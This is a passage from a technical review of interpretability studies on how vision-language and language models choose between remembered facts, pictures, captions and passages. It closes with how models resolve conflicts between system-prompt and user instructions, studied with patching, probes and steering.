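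Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report this patch at one layer per model. To find when the colour information leaves the image tokens, researchers would have to repeat the patch at every layer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports patches at every layer in a text-only experiment, in which swapping a name in the prompt misled the model. Copying the original name's vectors back in restored 93% of the correct answer's lead at layer 12, 56% at layer 16 and almost nothing at layer 24. By layer 24, the information from the name had moved to other tokens.

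### Why last-token patching failed

The layer that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched helps explain why replacing the last token had so little effect. Their worked examples label it as layer 12 in LLaVA-v1.5, 19 in InternVL2 and 18 in Qwen2-VL, about two layers before the average crossover in each model. At that point the last token did not yet favour the picture's colour, so it may have held little colour information to replace. Even if the patch removed some, later attention heads could copy "blue" again from the image tokens, which the patch did not change.

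The team concludes that last-token patching fails because an image's information is spread over many tokens. That is part of the reason, but the same patch might have worked at a later layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that in text-only models, patching worked at the subject's token in early layers and at the final token in late ones.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, patched only the last token and found large effects. They used the same recoloured picture in both runs and changed the question from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?" Both runs therefore contained the same sources, as in Minder and colleagues' text experiments. In models that process the picture before the question, the image tokens have identical vectors in both runs, so later heads can't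 undo the patch by copying a different colour from the picture.

As a check, they also kept the question the same and swapped the picture, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had done. Last-token patching still worked, and it gained most of its effect in the second half of the network. The type of swap therefore can't fully explain the 0–1% in the earlier study, and the depth of the patch must also matter. The two studies used different models, but patching at each layer of the earlier study's models would probably have shown that the last token carried the colour at some depths.

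### A late window for the choice

Lietzow and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. The models named an object's usual colour correctly more than 90% of the time when the picture showed that colour, but only 17.7–55.7% of the time when the picture was recoloured. For the internal analysis, the team kept only the pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467. The results therefore explain how models ignore a picture when they succeed in doing so, and only indirectly why they usually fail.

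They measured each patch with a restoration score, based on how far the usual colour leads the picture's colour:

score = (lead after patching − lead before patching) / (lead in the source run − lead before patching)

In an invented example, red leads blue by 4 points after the "usually" question and trails by 6 after the "here" question. Copying the last token's vector from the "here" run into the "usually" run changes red's lead from 4 to −1, so the answer changes to blue. The score is (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.5.

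The team defined the critical window as the shortest range of layers that supplies at least 80% of the total gain in this score. The windows were 7 to 16 layers long and began 52–76% of the way through the network.

Patches favouring the picture's colour also took effect earlier, changing half of the answers 3 to 19 layers before patches in the opposite direction did. Lietzow and colleagues infer that visual information is in place first and that memory has to override it. But the number of changed answers also depends on how strongly the model favoured each answer initially. In the invented example, a score of 0.5 in the opposite direction would change red's lead from −6 to −1, so the model would still answer blue. The restoration scores account for this difference in starting leads and also rose earlier for the picture's colour, which gives the inference some support.

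The largest gap, in LLaVA-NeXT, is less convincing because patches favouring memory did not change half of the answers until layer 31 of 32. By then, a patch mostly transfers the finished answer.

### Heads that let memory win

The team next patched one attention head at a time and selected the heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average along the main direction of variation. These made up between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads in each model. Such a cut-off selects a small share of almost any collection, so the percentage alone doesn't show that few heads matter, and removing the heads is a better test.

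Some of the selected heads pushed the model towards the answer from the run that supplied the patch, and others pushed it away from that answer. The table shows the effect of setting the first group's output to zero at the last token.

| Model | Usual colour named despite a recoloured picture (%) | Heads removed | Memory answers changed (%) | Context answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 17.7 | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
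| Qwen-VL 7B | 55.7 | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4 | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6 | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these few heads, the models mostly named the colour in the picture even when the question asked for the usual one. Removing the heads that promoted the pictured colour changed at most 19.2% of memory answers. How concentrated the effect was varied by model. Removing a single head in layer 15 of PaliGemma 3B changed 58.7% of memory answers, while removing any single head in Qwen-VL 7B changed at most 9.4%. Removing MLPs generally had less effect, although removing three late ones in Qwen-VL 3B changed 74.0% of memory answers, nearly as many as removing the heads did.

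Lietzow and colleagues divide the heads into writing heads and routing heads. Writing heads, found in late layers, add the answer itself to the residual stream. The researchers took the difference in such a head's output between the two questions and projected it onto the vocabulary. The picture's colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. Most of the other selected heads almost never showed this, so the researchers call them routing heads and argue that they control which information reaches the last token.

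In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads' attention to the picture was on average 19 to 24 percentage points higher after the "here" question than after the "usually" question. A selection signal in the heads' input could cause this shift, but the study doesn't trace one.

In PaliGemma, the heads attended to the picture about equally after both questions but took different information from it. This may be because PaliGemma lets image tokens take in information from the question, which could change the image tokens' vectors before these heads read them.

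### Is the picture the default?

The results in the table depend on how the team chose the heads. They suggest that models follow the picture unless a small group of heads overrides it, but the team found those heads by comparing two questions about the same picture, a method suited to finding heads that respond to the word "usually". When the team chose heads by swapping the picture instead, removing them from Qwen-VL 3B changed 40.6% of context answers and only 1.4% of memory answers. In LLaVA-NeXT the figures were 32.1% and 3.8%, and Qwen-VL 7B showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

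Only the two PaliGemma models still lost more memory answers than context answers. So context answers also depend on particular heads, at least in the other three models. They seem harder to disrupt, though, since neither set of heads changed most of them in any model.

The heads aren't specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on pictures from WHOOPS!, a collection of scenes that defy common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and recovered 66 of the 74 heads in the table. Removing the heads selected on these scenes changed 38–59% of memory answers and 4–14% of context answers, a difference that was statistically significant in four of the five models. There were only 17 to 33 examples per model.

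Whether models favour the picture over memory by default also depends on what the question is about. Li and colleagues tested six newer models on five types of conflict, including an Eiffel Tower in a desert and a pencil that outweighs a basketball. They gave each model the same picture and question with an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore it. Before any further training, the models leaned towards the picture on colour and size, but towards memory on scenes, counts and weights.

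Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models before patching because the original models rarely obeyed both instructions on the same example. Swapping the attention output at the last token transferred the choice of source in all six models. The important layers formed a band in the middle-to-upper part of each network, and the widest, in Qwen3.5-4B, spanned layers 10 to 21. These bands broadly agree with Lietzow and colleagues' windows, although fine-tuning may have changed where the models make the choice.

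### Agreement with the earlier head study

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, had already applied their method for text conflicts to pictures. They paired WHOOPS! pictures with unfinished sentences. For example, a picture of a wolf howling at the sun came with "The wolf is howling at the", which the model could complete with "moon" from memory or "sun" from the picture. Adding the picture cut the share of examples in which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the memory answer to 27%.

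Logit-lens measurements showed that attention favoured the picture's answer from about layer 15, most strongly in the last four layers, while MLPs in the upper layers favoured the answer from memory. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer gave the picture about 60% of their attention, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured the answer from memory.

To test these heads, they changed how much attention the last token paid to each part of the prompt:

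- in heads favouring the picture, attention to image tokens × (1 − λ)
- in heads favouring memory, attention to text tokens × (1 + λ)

With λ up to 3, the memory answer was more likely than the picture's answer in up to 74% of LLaVA-NeXT's examples. Changing 100 random heads had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. But the 74% figure compares only two words. At λ = 3, the memory answer's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3rd to 31st, so the model often wouldn't have produced it. This value of λ is also extreme, because it multiplies attention to the picture by −2, which makes a head subtract what it would normally copy.

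Ortu and colleagues argue that the heads favouring the picture deal specifically with conflicts. Blocking these heads' attention to the picture left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a test in which models say whether a given object is present. The heads therefore aren't needed for that task, but other heads may do the same work when the question is simple. The picture-favouring heads do seem to generalise to other conflicts, since 13 of LLaVA-NeXT's 20 were the same when the team repeated the search on Visual CounterFact.

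Four of the studies used LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Method and question | What happens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lietzow and colleagues | Patching, "here" into "usually" | Half of the memory answers change | 12 |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Logit lens, "What color is the …?" | The context answer overtakes | 12.7 on average |
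| Ortu and colleagues | Logit lens on attention output, unfinished sentence | Attention begins to favour the context answer | about 15 |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Logit lens, "What color are most …?" | The context answer overtakes, when it does | last few |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Patching, "usually" into "here" | Half of the context answers change | 31 |

The two crossovers are far apart even though both were measured with the logit lens on the same model, using pictures from the same dataset. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked the model for the memory answer, which gave that answer more support and probably delayed the crossover. The two patching results are even further apart, though the experiments differ only in which question's vector the team copied.

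### Steering the choice and steering the colour

The steering results also depend on which prompts the researchers compared. Golovanevsky and colleagues took the last token's activations for a question about "this" strawberry and subtracted those for a question about "most" strawberries, using the same recoloured pictures. They averaged the differences into a vector and added it to the last token over several neighbouring layers. Among colour questions that the models had answered wrongly, adding the vector changed 90–94% of memory answers to context answers, and subtracting it changed 46–57% of context answers to memory answers. In LLaVA-Next, layers 16 to 19 worked best for moving answers towards the picture, and layers 11 to 18 worked best for moving them towards memory.

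Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared pictures instead of questions, subtracting the average activation for normal pictures from the average for recoloured ones. Adding the result to every token raised the share of correct answers by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points at the best of the layers they tested. A more elaborate version, which adjusted 100 features learned by a second network, improved accuracy by at most 3.8 points, a net gain of 11 pictures out of 293.

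The models were already right on 84–88% of these pictures, so there was less room to improve than the other study's percentages suggest. The vector itself may also have limited the improvement. Averaging partly cancels the different colours, as it may have done with the hinted letters in Joswin and colleagues' study, and what remains may represent "an unusual colour" more than "answer from the picture". Golovanevsky and colleagues' vector comes from changing the question, so it is closer to a selection signal.

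The effect also depended on the layer of the intervention. In InternVL2, whose average crossover is at layer 21, the simpler vector gained 3.4 points at layer 3, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 points at layer 26. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the crossover shows where the decision becomes visible, not where to change it.

Li and colleagues learned a single direction from their two instructions, using a method Minder and colleagues developed for text. They then applied it to the original models, with no fine-tuning and no instruction in the prompt. The models preferred the right answer for both sources on 37.7% of examples, compared with 14.7% when the prompt contained a written instruction. A random direction at the same layers reached only 5.9%, so the gain depends on the learned direction.

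## Blocking and tracing attention between images, text and entity names

Most of the experiments so far looked for the choice of source at the last token. But recall of a fact begins at the tokens that identify its subject, and the rest of the prompt can change the representations of those tokens many layers before an answer forms. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that vision-language models often accept a false statement about a building when the question names the building, but answer from memory when the question includes a picture of it instead. They attribute the difference to timing at the entity's tokens.

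### The same entity, named or pictured

Each prompt began with a short passage about a celebrity, building or artwork that contained one false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. A question about the same fact followed. It identified the entity either by name or by a picture, while the passage always used the name.

The team tested each model only on entities it could identify in the picture, and only on facts it recalled correctly from both the name and the picture without a passage. This left over 1,000 of the 37,970 conflicts for each model. Another language model judged whether each answer matched memory, the passage or neither. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched memory for the three relations with the largest gaps.

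| Model | Building's country: named | Pictured | Artwork's artist: named | Pictured | Celebrity's occupation: named | Pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.23 | 83.04 | 5.56 | 37.41 | 9.65 | 24.56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.59 | 2.94 | 13.10 | 6.67 | 11.57 | 13.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.81 | 34.80 | 3.95 | 52.19 | 25.61 | 60.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.88 | 83.39 | 24.24 | 63.64 | 42.95 | 59.94 |
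| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.17 | 55.51 | 14.52 | 24.45 | 14.37 | 21.56 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.76 | 98.88 | 25.93 | 74.54 | 48.91 | 77.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91.11 | 98.33 | 37.40 | 84.73 | 59.80 | 74.51 |

Gemma-3-12B has the largest gap, 81 percentage points on buildings. The two Ministral models mostly answered from memory even when the question named the building, so their gap could only be small. Gemma-3-27B has almost no gap, and on artists it answered from memory more often for names than for pictures. Size alone can't explain this, because the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a gap on all three relations.

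The gap also depends on which fact is asked about. Gemma-3-12B, for example, gave a celebrity's real birth year 2.94% of the time in both conditions. Some relations had too few examples to judge the gap. Only ten questions about architects could be used to test Ministral-3-8B, because it lacked the knowledge needed for the others.

### How a passage can weaken recall

For the internal experiments, the team used the smallest model of each family and the three relations in the table. They measured the model's preference as

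M = log P(memory answer) − log P(context answer)

so a positive value favours memory.

They first removed the MLPs that add stored facts at the entity's tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time. When the question used a picture, this moved M strongly towards the context answer, close to its level for names. The effect was much smaller when the question used a name. The early MLPs mattered most in Gemma and Qwen, and those in layers 9 to 14 in Ministral.

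This suggests that the MLPs supply the memory answer for pictures, but they may also help the model recognise the picture. A model that no longer recognised the Eiffel Tower would probably give the passage's answer, since the passage describes only one building. The team checked that few answers matched neither source, but a model that failed to recognise the picture could still pass that check by giving the passage's answer.

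The MLPs may have mattered less for names because recall from a name is weaker to begin with, so the passage easily outweighs it, or because the passage reduces recall by changing the MLPs' input. To find out, the team blocked attention from the entity's tokens to the passage, starting at layer 0 and extending the block to higher layers. All other tokens, including the last, could still attend to the passage. M moved sharply towards memory for names but only slightly for pictures.

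Blocking attention could change the answer directly or by changing what the MLPs do next. The team therefore repeated the experiment while restoring the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens to their values from the normal run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is −4 normally, 2 with attention blocked, and −3 with attention blocked and the MLP outputs restored. Then

total effect of blocking = 2 − (−4) = 6

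effect with MLP outputs restored = −3 − (−4) = 1

so five of the six points depend on the MLPs. The real results for names followed this pattern in all three models, because restoring the MLP outputs removed most of the shift towards memory. For pictures, restoring them changed little.

Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention to the passage suppresses recall at the name's tokens. The restoration experiment alone can't rule out that the MLPs add the passage's answer, because it restores their full outputs. But if they did, removing them should have moved the answers for names towards memory, and the first experiment found little effect.

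### Copying late image vectors back to the start

The proposed reason pictures escape suppression is that the model needs more layers to identify what they show. By the time it can connect the picture to the name in the passage, the MLPs have already retrieved the fact.

The team tested this with back-patching, which copies vectors from a later layer into an earlier one so that the network processes them again. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had used it in text models on questions that need two facts, where the model may work out the first fact only after the layers that store the second. In this test, the team ran the model without the false passage, took the image tokens' vectors from a layer in the second half of the network, and copied them into the first layer of the run with the passage.

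The share of memory answers fell towards the rate for names in all three models. Gemma reached that rate even with vectors from around the middle of the network, while Ministral reached it only with vectors from later layers. When the vectors came from about layer 30 or above, more of Ministral's answers matched neither source, so the copied vectors no longer worked properly.

The patch might also have succeeded by making the picture harder to recognise. However, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) found that back-patching made three models more accurate on image tasks. On average, it closed about a third of the gap between image and text versions of the same task, so the copied vectors can remain useful. But *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) found little benefit in three LLaVA models. Back-patching recovered 13% of the difference in factual recall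 between pictures and names, compared with 16% for a control that inserted the text model's MLP outputs at random positions.

### Late recognition or a failed match

Venhoff and colleagues had also proposed that models recognise pictures too late, but to explain the opposite problem, poor recall. They found that 11 of 14 vision-language models recalled facts less accurately from pictures than their underlying language models did from names. In the LLaVA models, probes could identify the pictured object reliably only in the middle-to-late layers, after the early MLPs that help with recall. Late recognition would then make models less likely to answer from memory. Both accounts could be true if recognition sometimes comes early enough for recall but too late for the passage to interfere. Paraselli and colleagues kept only facts that a model could recall from the picture, which favours such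 cases.

The same probes identified the pictured object accurately at every layer of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet both models have large gaps in the table. The probes therefore give no support for late recognition of buildings in these two models. They don't rule it out either, because distinguishing only 50 classes of object is easier than recognising a particular building or painting.

Paraselli and colleagues tested a change to the passage that suggests a better explanation. They replaced the name with a picture, so that the passage said "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". When the question used the same picture, memory answers fell in all three models to about the rate for names in the original prompts. A different picture of the same entity had a weaker effect. When the question used the name, memory answers rose.

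Slow recognition can't explain this on its own, because the model has to recognise the same picture in the question either way. The change affects how easily early layers can match the entity in the question to the one in the passage. Two copies of a picture have similar representations from the start, as do two copies of a name, but a name and a picture don't. The researchers partly agree, concluding that suppression requires the two representations to align early. In Qwen and Gemma, removing early MLPs now mattered for names, as it had for pictures in the original prompts.

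The exceptions fit this version better, though not completely. In Gemma-3-27B, blocking attention to the passage moved answers towards memory whether the question used a picture or a name, so the passage was suppressing recall in both cases. The experiment doesn't show how this model connects a picture to a name so early. For birth years, removing the MLPs didn't move answers towards the passage in either condition. If these MLPs don't supply birth years, the passage has no recall to suppress there, so we shouldn't expect a gap. Ministral is harder to explain, because it gave the memory answer for 89% of named buildings even though the passage used the same names.

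Asking the models to write down the entity's name, reason for three or four sentences and then answer made little difference overall. The gap between pictures and names, averaged over the relations tested, rose from 24 to 27 percentage points in Qwen and stayed at about 30 in Ministral. In Gemma it shrank from 27 to 16, but only because memory answers for names rose from 4% to 15%. If late recognition were the whole problem, writing the name should have helped, since the model could then match it to the passage. It may not have helped because the picture comes before the reasoning, so its vectors stay the same and later tokens can still draw the remembered fact from them.

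### Pictures with the wrong caption

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025), both conflicting sources are in the prompt. A picture of a dog might have the caption "A photo of a cat", and the model has to report either what the picture shows or what the caption says. The question lists five options, including both answers.

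Hua and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter models on five sets of pictures. Nearly all were less accurate when given a picture and a conflicting caption than when given only the source they were asked to report, and most errors named the other source's answer. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble reporting captions than pictures, so they favoured the picture. Qwen2.5-VL handled both on the ordinary photographs of Pascal VOC, but on the very small pictures of CIFAR-10 it reported the picture correctly only 34.5% of the time.

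The models made these errors even though they still represented both sources. After the early layers, probes on Pascal VOC could decode both the picture's class and the caption's class, regardless of which one the question asked for. Probes for whether the two classes agreed reached their best accuracy later, at nearly 100% in the final layers. This order suggests that the models represent each source before they represent the conflict.

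To see which source shaped the representations more, the team clustered the vectors at each layer and checked whether the clusters matched the pictures' classes or the captions'. On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters matched whichever source the question asked about. On CIFAR-100, they matched the caption even when the question was about the picture. Across models and datasets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with how much better the clusters matched the requested source than the other one. This was measured at the last layer, where the vectors largely reflect the coming answer, so a strong correlation is unsurprising.

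Hua and colleagues then multiplied the output of individual heads at the last token by factors from −10 to 10. They call one head in layer 11 of Qwen2.5-VL a router head because it favoured the source requested in the question. Promotion heads always favoured the same source, regardless of the request. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when one head's output was multiplied by ten.

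| Head strengthened | Photographs: report picture | Photographs: report caption | CIFAR-10: report picture | CIFAR-10: report caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router head, layer 11 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Picture head, layer 19 | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption head, layer 13 | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The router head behaves as expected of a component that writes or carries a selection signal, and it comes before the two promotion heads. But the team studied the heads separately, so they don't know whether the router head influences the others. They also chose these heads partly because strengthening them improved accuracy. With the router head strengthened, the model still misreported most CIFAR-10 pictures, and its accuracy on captions fell from 78.1% to 73.2% on a set of bird pictures.

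Models also have no fixed preference for text or images. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted their memory, either as text or as an image of the same text. Most models followed the passage slightly more often when it was an image. This is compatible with the results for buildings, because the image contains the evidence in this study but identifies the subject in the building experiments.

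When the prompt contained two conflicting passages, one as text and one as an image, their order often determined which one the model favoured. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured whichever came last. On a scale from −100 for text to 100 for images, it scored −69 when the image came first and 74 when the text came first. Changing the order reversed the preference of 8 of the 13 models on that dataset.

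Some of the difference between models arises before the language model's first layer. When Lee and colleagues prepared single-passage images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. The reverse change had little effect on LLaVA.

### Pictures can act through the question

An image can influence the answer without the last token reading the image tokens directly. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran models on two pictures with the same question and copied the vectors of the image tokens, the text tokens or the last token from one run to the other. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to name an object, copying the text tokens had no effect at any layer, so the last token was reading the object from the image tokens. For questions about the relative position of two objects, the information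 first moved into the question's tokens, and the last token read it from there.

The route also depended on the prompt's wording. Object naming relied much more on the question's tokens when the prompt listed the possible answers. Hua and colleagues' prompts also listed options, so the picture's class may have reached the question's tokens before the last token took information from either source.

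In Salazar and colleagues' experiments, stopping the last token from reading the image hardly changed accuracy on any task, even naming objects, where patching had shown that the model normally uses this route. The model could use information in the text tokens instead, so a small effect of blocking doesn't prove that a connection is unimportant. The same caution applies to Paraselli and colleagues' experiment with pictured buildings. When they blocked the direct connection, the tokens after the picture could still read both the picture and the passage.

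*Back to the Question* (2026) found that irrelevant pictures can lead Qwen2.5-VL-7B to a wrong answer indirectly, through the text tokens. The last token gave over 90% of its attention to text, even with five extra pictures in the prompt. Blocking the text tokens' access to the irrelevant pictures in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the wrong answers those pictures had caused. Blocking every connection from the pictures in the same layers corrected only slightly more, 56%.

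### Text can change the image tokens

Text can also influence image tokens if it comes before the picture. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put a question before pictures of coloured shapes and examined the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Probes could detect from an object's tokens whether the question referred to that object. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle-to-late layers. When the prompt described the objects without asking anything, accuracy stayed near chance in all layers.

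To turn this difference into a vector, the team took an object's representation when the question referred to it and subtracted its representation when the question didn't. They then added the vector to the representations of other objects. For example, when the question asked how many green shapes there were, adding it to a blue cross could raise the answer from one to two. In Qwen, such changes worked about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on photographs.

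In later layers, the question also strengthened particular features of the object it referred to. If the model had to name the shape to the left of a blue square, that shape's tokens came to represent its own colour and form more strongly. To test whether this affects the answer, Song and colleagues froze the tokens of the object in question from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers couldn't update them. They measured

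gap = score of the correct colour − score of the other object's colour

Freezing the image tokens reduced the gap at every starting layer, including the last few, though starting later generally reduced it less. Late changes to these tokens therefore contribute to the model's confidence. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the strengthened colour, because freezing also blocks all other updates to the tokens. It also measures a change in confidence, not how often the answer changes.

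Other experiments suggest that these late changes often matter little for accuracy. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced the computations at image tokens with averages. This often had little effect on accuracy in early and late layers, but accuracy fell much more when the replacement extended into the middle layers. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, copied image-token vectors from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15–17 and found almost no change in the output. They conclude that the vectors barely change between those layers. But the last token may already have received the image information it needs by layer 15, in which case the content of the image tokens would no longer affect the output. The study also used a single counting question.

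Song and colleagues show that text can alter how a model represents a picture. Their prompts contained questions rather than false claims, so they don't show that a false caption makes a model represent a blue strawberry as red. In most vision-language models, text can't alter the representation of a picture that comes before it. In Paraselli and colleagues' prompts, the passage came before the picture and could have altered its representation, but blocking the connection from the passage to the picture had little effect.

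### What reaches the last token

Memory and context still add points to their own answers at the last token, but one source can change how much the other adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that late heads would normally add 6 points for Paris from the name "Eiffel Tower" and 5 points for Tokyo from the passage. If the passage weakens recall at the name's tokens and reduces Paris to 2 points, Tokyo wins by 5 to 2. A researcher who examined only the last token would find strong context heads and weak memory heads, and would place the decision in the late layers, even though the change that reversed the result happened earlier, at the name.

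For named entities, Paraselli and colleagues' experiments support this early interference. For pictures, memory seems to reach the last token with less interference from the passage, so late competition between two largely intact sources is a better description. Hua and colleagues' probes don't show which description fits captions, because a source can remain readable at every layer and still lose most of its influence. A more direct test would copy the entity's vectors from a run without the passage into a run with it, then measure whether the late memory heads contribute more to the true answer.

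## Probes and steering when instructions conflict

A system prompt might require every answer to be in English when the user asks for Spanish. This conflict is about whose instruction has authority, which no fact in the model's memory can settle. Most developers intend the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing rules, to outrank the user's message, and the user's message to outrank text that the model retrieves from documents and other tools.

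Conflicts between instructions are harder to trace than factual ones. If the competing answers are "Paris" and "London", the logit lens can track the score of each from layer to layer, but an instruction to write in the present tense affects the whole reply without specifying any particular word. A model can also mix the two instructions or follow neither. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on probes, attention measurements and steering.

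### Forty-one pairs of instructions

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of requirements that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing in valid JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English, and beginning with "Hello" or with "Greetings". They put each requirement in the system prompt in turn and used short programs to check which one a reply followed. All eight models met a requirement at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When requirements conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

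A low share could simply mean that a model prefers whichever instruction comes last. The team therefore ran a same-channel control, with both requirements in one user message, and calculated

system authority = share following the system prompt − share following the first requirement in the control

The result was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, close to zero for two models, and −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. The team calls Llama "anti-hierarchy" because it followed the system prompt less often than expected from the control.

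But the control changes the number of messages as well as the role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 models on conflicts in which only the message boundary changed. Among replies that followed one of the two conflicting lines, 72–95% followed the first when both lines were in one message, but only 23–63% did when the lines were in separate messages. Suppose a model follows the first line 80% of the time in one message and 45% of the time across two. If it also follows the system prompt 45% of the time, its system authority is 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35, even though the system role had no effect. Gemma's positive score is harder to explain this way, because splitting the lines into two messages lowered the first line's share in all 14 models.

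The system role may still have an effect of its own. Laddha and colleagues also put the same labelled policy first, in either a system or a user message. When choosing a tool or a place to save a file, all 14 models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. None of them was a Llama model, so Llama's −0.29 could come from the role, the message boundary or both.

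### What the probes predict

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on the last prompt token to predict which instruction Llama would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 (chance is 0.5) at layer 26 of 32. A classifier given only the pair of requirements, the wording style and which requirement was in the system prompt scored 0.80. The gap was similar in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 against 0.75) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 against 0.77).

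The surface features may explain more than the 0.80 suggests. Suppose a model always prefers plain English to JSON and bullet points to numbered lists. Which instruction the model follows then depends on the combination of the pair and its arrangement, but this classifier gives each feature a fixed weight, so it can't represent that combination. By layer 26, the probe may also be detecting the first word of the coming reply, such as "Hello".

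The probe also does not seem to detect a general signal that the system prompt wins. Probes trained on one category of requirement and tested on others had an average accuracy of 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within the same category. High accuracy on the full set may therefore come from many narrow regularities.

The team compared three ways of training a probe. Peak accuracy was 0.81 for the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, 0.92 for logistic regression, and 0.97 for a version of the difference adjusted for variation within each group. The methods found very different directions in the same activations, with an average similarity between pairs of only 0.02 to 0.30, where 0 means at right angles and 1 means parallel.

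### Why a good separator can steer badly

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then added several directions to Llama's residual stream after layer 12, using four of the 41 pairs. They excluded incoherent replies because one setting appeared to double the share of replies that followed the system prompt, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops. The table gives the share of the remaining replies that followed the system prompt.

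| Direction added | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Probe for a single pair, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Direction that best separates the outcomes | 0.156 |

Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes hardly changed them. To see how this can happen, suppose the last token's vector has only two numbers, control and trace. Later layers use control, together with information from other tokens, to choose an instruction. They ignore trace, which is a by-product of the prompt's wording. Trace can still predict the choice well if the wording also influences the choice through other tokens.

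Suppose the averages for system-following and user-following replies differ by 4 in control and by 1 in trace. Control varies a lot within each group, with a standard deviation of 4, while trace has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The variance-adjusted method divides each difference by the variance:

(4 / 4², 1 / 0.25²) = (0.25, 16)

Scaled to length 1, this direction is about (0.016, 1), so it is almost entirely trace. The plain difference between the averages, (4, 1), scales to about (0.97, 0.24).

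| | Control | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe that uses only this number | 69% | 98% |
| Change after adding 7 units of the separating direction | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Change after adding 7 units of the plain difference | 6.8 | 1.7 |

The accuracies assume that both numbers follow a bell curve. Relying on trace is right for classification, but adding the resulting direction barely changes the number that later layers use. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting their one-dimensional signal for its effect on the answer.

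The example doesn't show why averaging the four probes worked. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each pair and keep what they share. Some results fit a shared signal for following the system prompt. With the list and greeting pairs, steering succeeded whichever requirement was in the system prompt. With the other two pairs, it worked in only one arrangement. The model switched to plain English when the system prompt required it, but steering failed to produce JSON when the system prompt required that. For these pairs, the vector may have pushed the model toward a kind of output more than toward a source of instructions.

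Some replies counted as successes were also poor. In one case, the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model wrote gloomy sentences in the future tense, which the checking program counted as present. In another, the model opened with "Hello" as required and then said it couldn't engage in conversation. Steering was tested on only one model and on the same four pairs that supplied the directions, so the other 37 pairs remain untested.

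### System prompts and social authority

Wording can also signal an instruction's authority. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts inside a single user message. The single-message prompts attributed the two instructions to a CEO and an intern, a scientific journal and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. The dataset contained 120,000 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B.

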